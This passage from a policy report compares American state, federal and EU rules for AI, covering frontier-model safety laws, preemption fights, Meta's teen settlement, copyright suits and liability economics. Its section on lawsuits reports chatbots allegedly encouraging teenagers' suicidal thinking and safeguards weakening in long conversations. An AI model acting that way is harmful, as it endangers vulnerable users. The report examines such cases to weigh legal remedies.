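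| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same as California | Providers of models above 10²⁵ operations, whatever their revenue |
| Published safety plan | Yes, with a yearly review | Yes, with a yearly review | Under the Code, the plan goes to the AI Office; the Act doesn't require publication |
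| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same imminent risks | "Without undue delay" under the Act; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Outside review | Companies explain how they use outside assessors; no compulsory audit | Same as California | The AI Office can evaluate a model and appoint outside experts |
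| Power to stop a release | None | None | No approval needed beforehand, but the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

"Very similar" fairly describes the documents that the EU and the states require from companies. A developer that has prepared a safety framework, risk assessments and an incident procedure for the EU has done most of the work required by California and New York. An earlier California law also requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about the data they used, similar to the EU's public summary of training data.

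The EU and California rules differ when a company documents everything and releases a dangerous model anyway. The Commission can demand access to the model, order changes and take it off the market, while California can go to court for a penalty if the company has broken one of its duties. For a company with €40 billion in sales, the largest EU fine is more than a thousand times California's maximum for a single violation. Fisher Phillips, an American employment law firm, notes that SB 53 has no "kill switch" requirement and no fixed testing regime. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024.

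On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act closely follows the other two. One large addition is that developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. This goes further than the EU's AI Act, which doesn't require model providers to commission a yearly audit. The disclosures to the state and the whistleblower rules begin in January 2027, but the audits and the duties on large developers' safety frameworks don't start until January 2028. The law firm Latham & Watkins puts the maximum penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that.

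Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have created a national standard in practice, since developers offer the same models everywhere. Illinois lawmakers estimated that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026) in Capitol News Illinois, and few developers would give that up. The argument seems right for published documents, because a framework that a company posts for Californians is also available to Texans. Other rights don't extend to other states as easily, since an incident report to New York gives officials in Ohio no power to act on it.

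### Colorado and automated decisions

Colorado passed the American law that most resembled the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems, then repealed it before it took effect. The 2024 Colorado AI Act would have required companies to take reasonable care that software used in decisions about jobs, loans or housing did not discriminate. Legislators postponed it to 30 June 2026, but on 14 May that year Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) calls a "lighter-touch regulatory regime".

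The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), mostly gives people information and a way to object. Suppose a landlord in Denver scores rental applications with software and rejects someone partly because of the score. From 1 January 2027, the landlord must post a notice that it uses such software. Within 30 days of the rejection, it must explain the software's role in plain language. The applicant can correct wrong personal data and ask for a person to reconsider the decision, although the landlord must offer human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

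The applicant can't sue under the new law. Only the attorney general can enforce it, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need four-tenths of one employee. Existing discrimination law still applies, and a company can't defend itself by showing that it followed the new rules.

Colorado's duties will start eleven months before the EU's postponed rules for AI in hiring and credit. The EU rules will require more because they also cover how a company builds the system. In Colorado, a company can sell a poorly built system as long as it documents the known limitations.

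In March 2025, Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed a Virginia bill that closely resembled parts of the EU's AI Act. *After the Virginia AI Bill Was Vetoed*, by the Washington research centre CSIS, found that the bill used the same four conditions as the AI Act to decide which systems are not high-risk, and that its drafters seemed to have borrowed the EU's rules on labelling AI-made content. But the bill gave developers only two obligations, while the AI Act has nine requirements for a high-risk system and ten more for the company behind it.

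A few narrower rules remain. An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in force since January 2026, bars employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against protected groups. But Babwah Brennen describes 2026 as a year of "near total collapse" for broad protection against discrimination by algorithms. This would be the weakest part of Virkkunen's comparison if the EU had not also postponed its own rules.

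### Companion chatbots and children

States have moved fastest on companion chatbots, which talk to users as a friend or partner would. California and New York passed the first laws in 2025. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires operators to make clear that the chatbot is not a person if users might reasonably think otherwise, and to have a procedure for conversations about suicide. Operators must also suggest a break at least every three hours to users they know are children. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

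State legislators introduced more than 100 companion-chatbot bills in 2026 and had enacted 14 by July, according to Babwah Brennen. Republicans controlled the government in eight of those states and Democrats in six. Most of the new laws build on the first two. The parties disagree mainly about age checks and parental controls, and Republicans tend to want more of both.

Here state laws do resemble Europe's, and the states sometimes acted first. California's chatbot law took effect seven months before the AI Act's duty to tell people they are dealing with AI, and the DSA's extra duties for ChatGPT come later still. In December 2025 a group of Republican and Democratic state lawmakers visited Paris and Brussels to exchange views. The German Marshall Fund's report on the trip, *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"*, calls children's safety the clearest point of convergence between the two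 sides.

The state laws are more specific than the European ones about what a chatbot must do, but they leave more of the work to the company. In July the California legislature was considering a bill that would make operators assess the risks to users before launching a chatbot, which is closer to what the EU requires of the largest platforms.

### How preemption works

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can preempt state law explicitly, with a statute that bars states from regulating a subject. If it doesn't, a judge may still find that federal law covers the subject so completely that states can't add their own rules. A judge can also strike down a state rule if a company can't obey both laws at once, or if the rule obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

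All of this depends on Congress having passed a law. If a developer misses California's 15-day deadline and the attorney general sues, the developer can't argue that a federal safety law for frontier models overrides SB 53, because no such law exists. If Congress passed one that barred states from regulating model development, the developer would cite it and the judge would probably dismiss the case.

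A president can't preempt state law by executive order, but a federal agency sometimes can by regulation, if Congress has given it the power. IAPP gives an example from the 1980s, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) banned some aggressive debt-collection tactics. Creditors complained that the agency was overriding state laws that allowed those tactics. An appeals court upheld the ban because the FTC had written it to displace state law only where the two directly conflicted. The FTC takes about seven years to make a rule of that kind.

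A state law can also be unconstitutional in itself, for instance because it restricts speech or burdens trade between states too heavily. A company or the Justice Department can challenge a law on such grounds without waiting for Congress.

### From the 2025 moratorium to the executive order

House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into the 2025 budget bill. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that party leaders were looking in November for another bill that could carry a similar ban. That attempt also failed.

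On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against what he called excessive state AI laws. According to The Next Web (2026), the order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, the Commerce Department to publish a list of burdensome ones, and the FTC to explain when federal law already overrides them. It also told officials to look into withholding federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. It exempted child safety from the push to override state laws.

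The first court test was over Colorado's 2024 AI law, which Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block in April 2026. The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, the first time it had intervened against a state's AI rules, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department argued that Colorado was violating the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, because the law made companies prevent unintended differences between groups but allowed some discrimination intended to increase diversity.

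No judge decided whether that was right. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to suspend the deadlines, since legislators might change the law anyway. A magistrate judge then paused enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*. The replacement law passed within weeks. Colorado had been reconsidering the law for two years, so the lawsuit wasn't the only reason for the change, but it shows that the administration can get a weaker law without winning a case.

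The FTC published its proposed policy statement in July. Arnold & Porter (2026), a law firm, explains that the agency wants to treat an AI company as deceptive if it secretly steers its product's answers toward an ideological goal. A state law that forces a company to change truthful answers would then conflict with the federal ban on deceiving consumers. For example, if a hiring model ranks men higher because past employers did, and a state makes the developer correct for this, the correction could mislead employers who expect the original ranking, under the FTC's theory.

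The theory has an obvious weakness, because the developer could obey both laws by telling employers about the correction. IAPP also points out that a policy statement is non-binding guidance and can't preempt anything that the underlying statute doesn't. Noah Kenney, an AI governance consultant, said in News From The States' *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) that the statement's real effect was "signaling and pressure, not legal preemption". By the time the proposal appeared, Colorado had repealed the provision that was its main example.

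The pressure may still have influenced legislators in other states. Twenty-nine states had enacted AI laws in 2026 by July, down from 39 at the same point in 2025. The number of laws fell by a smaller percentage, from 121 to 109. Babwah Brennen found no clear sign that states with more broadband money at stake were holding back, but he thinks the order helped push legislators toward subjects it had exempted, such as children's safety.

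### The bills in Congress

Congress has considered several ways to replace state laws with a federal one. In March 2026 the White House called for a law that would stop states from enforcing their own AI safety and discrimination rules. Technology companies and investors praised the plan, but lawmakers in states that had already passed such rules objected, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026).

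On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", in the words of Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In return, large developers would have to address catastrophic risks and disclose them. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the 269-page draft would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind.

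The quoted phrase would probably suspend SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law, which regulate developers. It seems less likely to affect Colorado's law or the companion-chatbot laws, which mostly regulate how companies use and offer AI. The headline about frozen consumer protections may therefore be too broad, although lawyers would certainly argue about where development ends. Within hours, some House Democrats opposed the draft, and unions and consumer groups criticized it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports one safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

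On 16 October Politico published Anthropic's own proposal, a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Outside evaluators would not need a licence to test models. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main safety bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The draft would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic conceded was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite. Even so, the power to block a model through a court would be stronger than any that California, New York or Illinois has.

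Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill's definitions would cover existing products. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

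None of these proposals has become law. In late September, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress might plausibly pass before the November elections was a fairly weak one about electricity costs.

### The case for one rule and the case for the states

Supporters of a single national rule say that companies can't reasonably follow fifty different ones, and that start-ups suffer most because they can't afford the lawyers. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), Trump's order also claims that some states regulate beyond their borders. The claim has some merit, because a California rule about how a company trains a model also affects people who use that model in other states. Texas voters have no say over the California legislators who, in effect, decide what a developer must do before Texans can use its model.

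The start-up argument is weak against the frontier laws, which put most of their duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The complaint about fifty rules is also weak against them, since three states have passed nearly the same law. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) calls the three very similar in scope and substance apart from the Illinois audit. Both arguments are stronger against the hundreds of narrower laws, because a small company selling a chatbot nationwide may face different age-check rules in each state.

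The states accept that uniformity has value. California's SB 53 overrides any rules on catastrophic risk that the state's cities and counties have adopted since the start of 2025. New York's law lets officials accept reports that a company files under a federal system in place of those the state requires, if the federal requirements are at least as strict. A federal law that kept or raised the states' standards would satisfy many people who now defend the state laws.

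They object to a federal ban on state laws that puts little in their place. Congress has passed no general AI safety law, and a state can act in a single legislative session when a new harm appears, as many did with companion chatbots. States can also try different rules before Congress picks one. If the yearly audits in Illinois turn out to be useless, the other 49 states can learn that without requiring audits themselves.

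### Will the state laws last?

The laws on children and chatbots look safest. Republican states have passed more of them than Democratic states have in 2026, and Trump exempted child safety from his order. A president who wanted to attack these laws would have to take on his own party's governors. It is reasonable to predict that guardrails for these products will survive federal opposition to regulation, partly because the federal government has little objection to them.

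The frontier laws are more exposed to a federal override. There are only three, and they are so similar that one sentence in a federal statute could suspend them all. Passing such a statute became harder in November, when Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, starting in January. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect that the elections won't end the patchwork of state laws but could lead to a federal standard.

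Trump can veto anything that Democrats pass, and they can refuse to pass a ban on state laws that comes without federal safety duties. If the two sides make a deal, it will probably combine preemption with such duties, as the Obernolte-Trahan and Anthropic drafts both did. Americans would still have guardrails for frontier models, and perhaps stronger ones. But these would need the president's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto, so the administration would have a large say in whether they became law.

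## How American lawsuits change technology products

A lawsuit can change a technology product without any new AI law. Lawyers mostly rely on much older rules, such as the duty not to sell a defective product and the ban on deceiving customers. A president can't overturn a verdict, though Congress could pass a statute limiting such lawsuits.

The largest recent example is Meta's August 2026 settlement with state attorneys general over teenagers' use of Instagram and Facebook. This social media case is only an analogy for AI, but families and at least one state have brought similar claims against chatbot companies, so the settlement is a useful guide to what those claims could achieve.

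### From an injury to a changed product

The states began investigating Instagram's effects on children in 2021 and sued in October 2023. Some joined a federal lawsuit in California, while others went to their own state courts. A complaint like this sets out what the company allegedly did, which laws it allegedly broke and what the plaintiff wants from it.

The company then usually asks the judge to dismiss the case. At this stage the judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides only whether the law would then offer a remedy. If a legal immunity covers what a technology company did, the company can win here however bad the alleged facts are.

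If the case isn't dismissed, it moves to discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant internal documents and let the other question its employees under oath. According to EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, the states relied heavily on Meta's own research and messages to argue that the company understood the risks to minors. The European Commission can also demand a company's documents, but it doesn't present them to a jury.

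The federal trial began in Oakland on 18 August 2026, with claims by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey going first as a test. The two sides had been negotiating for more than two years, according to their joint motion, published by the Oregon Department of Justice (2026). They settled eight days into the trial, which was due to last until October, before Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had given his expected testimony. According to Fortune (2026), the states' lawyers had signalled that about $200 billion was a realistic target at trial. The jury could also have awarded the states nothing, so both sides had reasons to settle.

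New Mexico's separate lawsuit against Meta, filed in December 2023, went to judgment without a settlement. The state argued, in part, that Meta had created a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that harms the community at large. New Mexico's First Judicial District Court (2026), in Santa Fe, ruled against Meta on 6 August, and EPIC puts the cost to the company at nearly $1 billion. Meta went to trial in Oakland less than two weeks later.

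The Oakland settlement was a consent judgment, meaning the parties wrote the terms and a judge made them a court order. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) describes the terms on Meta's treatment of teenagers as "judicially enforceable limits". If Meta switched off one of the protections, the states could ask the judge to enforce the order without having to prove again that Instagram harms anyone.

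### What Meta agreed to

The states accused Meta of designing features that drive compulsive use by children, despite knowing that this could harm them, and of misleading the public about the risks. They also alleged that Meta violated the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act by collecting data from children under 13. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing.

Instagram and Facebook now limit users aged 13 to 17 to a combined two hours a day and block them from midnight to 6 a.m. A parent can lift both restrictions, but the teenager can't, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). The Minnesota Attorney General's Office therefore slightly overstates the daily limit when it calls it a "hard cap" in *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to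 protect children* (2026).

The apps must also interrupt teenagers after 15 minutes of continuous use, and again at 60 and 90 minutes. Meta must silence notifications overnight and during school hours, hide like counts, remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and offer a feed that isn't personalised. It must respond to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. Within a year, it must be able to tell children, teenagers and adults apart to a set standard of accuracy.

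An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance for five years, according to IAPP. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) explains how this works. Meta and a committee of the offices of up to six attorneys general choose the auditor together. The auditor gets access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data, and can take concerns directly to the committee. If it finds a serious weakness, Meta has to write a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations aren't binding.

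The public may learn little from the audits. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states apparently have to keep the reports confidential. Parents would then have to trust others to read them.

The daily limit and the pauses last five years. Most of the other terms last ten, according to ConsumerAffairs (2026), which cites the California attorney general's office. A child who is eight today will be old enough for Instagram at about the time the daily limit expires.

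### What the different totals count

News reports differ on the settlement's total and the number of states involved. Most of the figures are correct, but the reports counted different things. The Minnesota announcement is a good place to start because it lists every participant and gives both the minimum total, $12.2 billion, and the maximum, $17.1 billion.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
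| $12.19 billion | The guaranteed payments over ten years, which Minnesota rounds to $12.2 billion |
| $16.68 billion | Reuters' own calculation of the most Meta could pay |
| $17.1 billion | The states' figure for the most Meta could pay, if its rivals accept similar terms |
| About $18 billion | The same maximum plus a separate settlement of more than $1 billion with Texas |
| 29 states | The states in the federal lawsuit |
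| 51 attorneys general | 47 states, the District of Columbia and three US territories |
| 52 attorneys general | Meta's count, which probably adds Texas |

Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* refers to 29 states because the federal judge could approve a judgment only for the states in the case before her. The other participants settled claims they had brought elsewhere or had not yet brought. Minnesota's list omits three states: Texas, which made its own deal; New Mexico, which had already won its own case; and Florida.

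The $420 million gap between Reuters' maximum and the states' is harder to explain. Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, said the total also covers Meta's conduct in the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal, according to MLex (2026). Minnesota's share of the privacy payment is $8.5 million. If the states divide that payment in the same proportions as the rest of the money, it would total a little under $500 million, which is close to the gap. This suggests, but does not confirm, that Reuters left the privacy payment out.

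The settlement's guaranteed $12.2 billion comes to $1.22 billion a year, or about 0.6% of the $201 billion in revenue that PBS reports for Meta in 2025. The payments alone would hardly force Meta to redesign anything. It more likely agreed because it feared a much larger verdict and the evidence still to come.

### Why the terms bind Meta and leave its rivals free

If a legislature passed a law with the same terms, the companies would challenge it in court. In November 2025, Meta challenged a California law about the feeds that social media companies show to minors. Meta's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) presents the company's feeds as the work of its employees, who write the moderation policies and design the algorithms that select the posts. If a feed is a company's own editorial work, the Constitution's protection of free speech makes it hard for a state to regulate.

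The plaintiffs might not have won the same terms at trial either. In November 2023, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who also presided over the states' case, ruled on families' related lawsuits against social media companies. She let the families sue over weak parental controls and age checks. But she held that federal law barred their claims that the platforms should have set default time limits or blocked use at night, the two best-known terms of the 2026 settlement. *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) reports that some observers complained that the states had won concessions that courts would have struck down as unconstitutional if a law or court order had imposed them.

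A settlement can be stricter and more detailed than a statute because a company can agree to terms that the government couldn't have forced on it. Having agreed, the company has little room to challenge those terms later. But a settlement binds only the companies that sign it. Meta's consent judgment, for example, doesn't stop a fifteen-year-old from opening TikTok when Instagram shuts at midnight. Meta itself says in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) that teenagers restricted on one app simply move to another.

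Roughly $5 billion of the Meta settlement's maximum value depends on rivals accepting equivalent rules and making comparable payments, which gives the states a financial reason to pursue those companies. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, calls this a "bounty" and could find no precedent for it. If TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube all accept such rules, Meta's daily limit drops to one hour per app, the overnight block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and both last ten years.

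A month later TikTok settled with Alabama on similar terms, some identically worded. Alabama gets $116.2 million up front and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with TikTok too. So the terms are spreading through the industry, roughly as Virkkunen would predict. But these industry-wide rules are coming from private negotiations in which one company pays officials to restrain its competitors. The judge pressed the lawyers on the details of the Meta deal, according to Law360, but she approved it the day the states announced it. A legislature would have had to vote on such rules, and TikTok's users could have voted against the legislators who supported them.

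### How similar are Europe's protections for teenagers?

The DSA requires online platforms that minors can use, except those run by small companies, to give minors a high level of privacy, safety and security. The law gives little detail on how to do this. The Commission published more detailed guidelines in July 2025, but they aren't binding. The very largest platforms must also assess and reduce risks, and OpenAI will soon have to do the same for ChatGPT.

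| | Meta settlement | DSA |
|---|---|---|
| Daily time limit | Two hours by default | None |
| Overnight use | Blocked from midnight to 6 a.m. | No block; the guidelines recommend turning off push notifications by default |
| Feed that isn't personalised | An option for teenagers | An option for everyone on the largest platforms |
| Advertising based on a minor's personal profile | Not among the terms the states announced | Banned |
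| Checking users' ages | Required, with accuracy targets | The law doesn't oblige platforms to collect extra data to check ages; the guidelines recommend checks for riskier services |
| Audits | Confidential, for five years | Yearly for the largest platforms, which must publish the reports with sensitive parts removed |
| Companies covered | Meta | All but small platforms |

These protections are similar in aim and in much of their content. Thierry Breton's count of 9 shared measures out of 12 is plausible if a general duty to keep minors safe includes the specific measures that would do so. But no line in the DSA entitles European teenagers or their parents to have Instagram switched off at midnight. The Next Web aptly describes the American terms as defaults that European law expects platforms to "work towards on their own".

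Europe goes further on design than Meta's American settlement. Jennifer King of Stanford University told Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement doesn't address infinite scroll, which keeps loading new posts so that a feed never ends. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications breached the DSA. If it confirms that finding, it could order TikTok to change its infinite scroll.

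On balance, "very similar" fairly describes the concerns but overstates how alike the protections are. American teenagers on Instagram have stricter, court-backed limits on their time. European teenagers have a wider set of rights across more apps, but those rights depend on how vigorously the Commission enforces them.

Neither set of rules fits chatbots well. The terms the states announced concern Instagram and Facebook. The DSA's general duty to protect minors applies to online platforms, but the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine. OpenAI therefore has to assess the risks to minors but doesn't have that general duty.

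### Suits over chatbots and self-harm

Megan Garcia of Florida brought the first prominent case. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with a character on Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented personalities. That October, she sued the company, its founders and Google, arguing that they had released a dangerously designed product and failed to warn families.

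In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and American law makes companies liable for defective products more readily than for harmful ideas. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, so no jury will decide whether the chatbot caused the death of Garcia's son. The companies didn't disclose the terms.

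Character.AI had already changed its product. In October 2025 it announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters, and the ban took effect the following month. Garcia's lawsuit was one reason, but probably not the only one, since California had just passed its law on companion chatbots and federal officials were asking the industry about children's safety.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025. Their son Adam had died by suicide that April, at 16, and they alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thinking over months of conversation. On the day they sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. A month later it introduced parental controls, which let parents set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and can alert them if the system detects signs of acute distress. Seven more lawsuits against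 OpenAI followed in November 2025, some over other deaths.

In both cases the company changed the product long before a trial and without a court order. These changes came faster than those in the Meta case, where almost three years passed between the complaint and the settlement. But they are company policies, which the company can reverse. If OpenAI weakened its parental controls, the Raines couldn't ask a judge to enforce them, as the states can with Meta's overnight block.

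A state lawsuit could produce a firmer result. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI in January 2026, relying partly on consumer protection law, as the states had when they sued Meta.

### The legal obstacles

Causation is usually the hardest thing for a family to prove. The family must show that the chatbot contributed to the death in a way the law recognises, even though the person may also have been depressed, isolated or in trouble at school. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to blame anyone else for a suicide. In its November 2025 response to the Raines, OpenAI argued that Adam had thought about suicide for years before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken the terms of use, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Chat logs help both sides, since they record what the chatbot told him as well as what he had already been thinking.

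Section 230, a 1996 law, protects internet companies from liability for what other people post. It was the basis for Judge Gonzalez Rogers's ruling on time limits. If a stranger's post on Facebook encourages a teenager to self-harm, Section 230 normally blocks a claim that treats Meta as the publisher of that post. A chatbot is different because the company's own system writes the words. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said that it wasn't meant to cover generative AI. Chatbot companies may therefore have less protection than social media companies, so courts could do more about AI than the Meta case suggests.

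Companies can also argue that a chatbot's answers are speech and that the Constitution protects the user's right to receive them. Character.AI made this argument against Garcia. Judge Conway wasn't prepared to accept at that early stage that the output was speech, but she left the question open, and the case settled before she had to decide it. If a higher court accepted the argument, many chatbot suits would be much harder to win.

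A family may never reach a judge, because many companies' terms of service require users to take disputes to arbitration, a private process with no jury and usually no public documents. One mother told a Senate hearing in September 2025 that Character.AI had tried to send her to arbitration under terms her son supposedly accepted at 15, which also limited the company's liability to $100. Courts often let minors cancel contracts, so an arbitration clause may not be enforceable against them, but arguing over it can delay a case for months.

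Attorneys general avoid several of these problems. They never agreed to the terms of service, so an arbitration clause doesn't bind them. If they sue over deception, they have to show that the company misled people about safety, not that it caused a particular child's illness. This is probably why the most detailed product changes so far have come from a state case. But such cases depend on elected officials deciding to sue. The Meta settlement leaves open the separate claims of individuals and school districts.

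### Copyright and training data

Authors and publishers have sued AI companies for copying their work to train models. The main question is whether this is fair use, an exception in American copyright law that allows some copying without permission. Judges consider several factors, including whether the copy serves a new purpose and whether it damages the market for the original.

Anthropic reached the largest settlement so far. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training its models on books was fair use, but that downloading pirated copies to build a permanent library was not. The law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work a company deliberately copies. The case covered about 480,000 books, so damages could in theory have reached about $72 billion. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 a book, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026, according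 to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, November 2026).

Anthropic also had to destroy the pirated files, but it didn't have to withdraw or retrain a model. The deal covers only past conduct, and it doesn't settle whether it is illegal for a model to reproduce passages from a book. No higher court reviewed Alsup's view that training is fair use. The same month as Alsup's ruling, another California judge, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta but warned that training on copyrighted books without permission will often be illegal, because large numbers of AI-written books could damage the market for human-written ones.

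On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court covering Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, ruled that ROSS Intelligence had not made fair use of summaries from Westlaw, a legal research service, when it trained a competing search tool. Copying a rival's material to build a substitute for it is especially hard to defend as fair use. The court distinguished the tool from generative AI, so it left open whether OpenAI or Google may train a chatbot on the same kind of material. A lawsuit can also take a small company's product off the market before a court rules. ROSS stopped operating in 2021, years before it lost, because it could no longer afford the litigation.

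The combined lawsuits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November 2026 (Authors Alliance, *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*). So far, American courts have made it expensive to train on pirated books but haven't produced a general rule about training. Europe has a formal rule. Copyright owners there can reserve their rights against commercial data mining, and the AI Act requires model providers to have a policy for respecting that choice, though it is difficult to check whether they follow it. An American novelist whose book was in the pirated library may have received $3,000, while the European right to opt out comes with no set payment.

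## When liability after harm protects as well as rules set in advance

A company that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has good reason to prevent it, even if no regulator has told it how. Lawsuits can then protect people as well as a safety code does. Virkkunen's comparison therefore depends on how often AI companies expect to pay in full.

The standard analysis is *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. It lists four considerations: whether the company or the government knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

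People who run a risky activity tend to understand it better than officials do, which usually favours liability. Liability also costs less to administer, since courts act only after an accident, while a regulator has to check everyone. But liability gives a company less reason to be careful if it couldn't pay for a disaster or doubts that anyone would trace the disaster back to it, and in those cases regulation has the advantage.

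### The model and an example

Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) puts this into mathematics. Let x be the amount a company spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h the size of the harm. The best x for society minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm:

x + p(x)h

The company should keep spending until another dollar of care prevents less than a dollar of expected harm. But a company that answers only to the courts makes a different calculation. Let w be its assets and q the chance that a court holds it liable after an accident. It can't pay more than it has, so it minimises

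x + p(x) · q · min(h, w)

where min(h, w) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. If q is 1 and the company can cover the harm, the two expressions are identical, and self-interest leads the company to the best level of care. Otherwise it tends to spend too little.

Suppose a $40 million precaution would cut the chance of a $10 billion harm from 2% to 1%. It prevents $100 million of expected harm, so the company ought to buy it. Whether it does depends on how much it expects to save in damages:

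| Company | Expected saving in damages | Buys the precaution? |
|---|---|---|
| Can pay $10 billion, always liable | $100 million | Yes |
| Has only $3 billion, always liable | $30 million | No |
| Can pay $10 billion, liable half the time | $50 million | Yes |
| Has only $3 billion, liable half the time | $15 million | No |

The company buys the precaution only if q × min(h, w) is more than $4 billion. Liability can therefore work even when companies often escape it, as with the rich company that escapes half the time. But the two weaknesses multiply, so a company with $5 billion would buy the precaution only if it expected to lose more than 80% of the time.

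### Chatbots, copyright and catastrophe

When a teenager harms himself after a chatbot encourages him to, the company has the conversation logs and its own test results, so it knows far more about the danger than any official. A large developer could also pay even a very large award to one family. The weak point is q, because families have trouble proving causation, overcoming free speech defenses and avoiding arbitration. Still, the parents usually know which product their child used, while most victims of pollution can't identify its source.

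Virkkunen's comparison is most convincing here, at least for the most serious injuries. It is much less convincing when a million teenagers each become slightly more anxious, because hardly any of them would sue. The threat of damages also does little to deter a small app maker with no money.

Copyright claims also suit the courts fairly well. The developer knows what it copied, and the owners can sue as a group. They don't have to prove how much they lost, because the law sets a range of damages for each work. The threat of those damages gave Anthropic a strong reason to settle, though it paid only about 2% of the theoretical maximum. But a company can respond only to liability it can predict, and American judges have been clear about pirated libraries but less clear about training.

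Now suppose a terrorist group uses a frontier model to help build a biological weapon. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, accepts that ordinary damages can't deal with a catastrophe of this size, because the award would bankrupt the company or the legal system might no longer function. The victims might also struggle to show which model helped and how much, especially if the group had downloaded and altered it. The developer understands its model, but it no longer has a clear advantage in knowledge, because intelligence agencies may know more about who is trying to build weapons.

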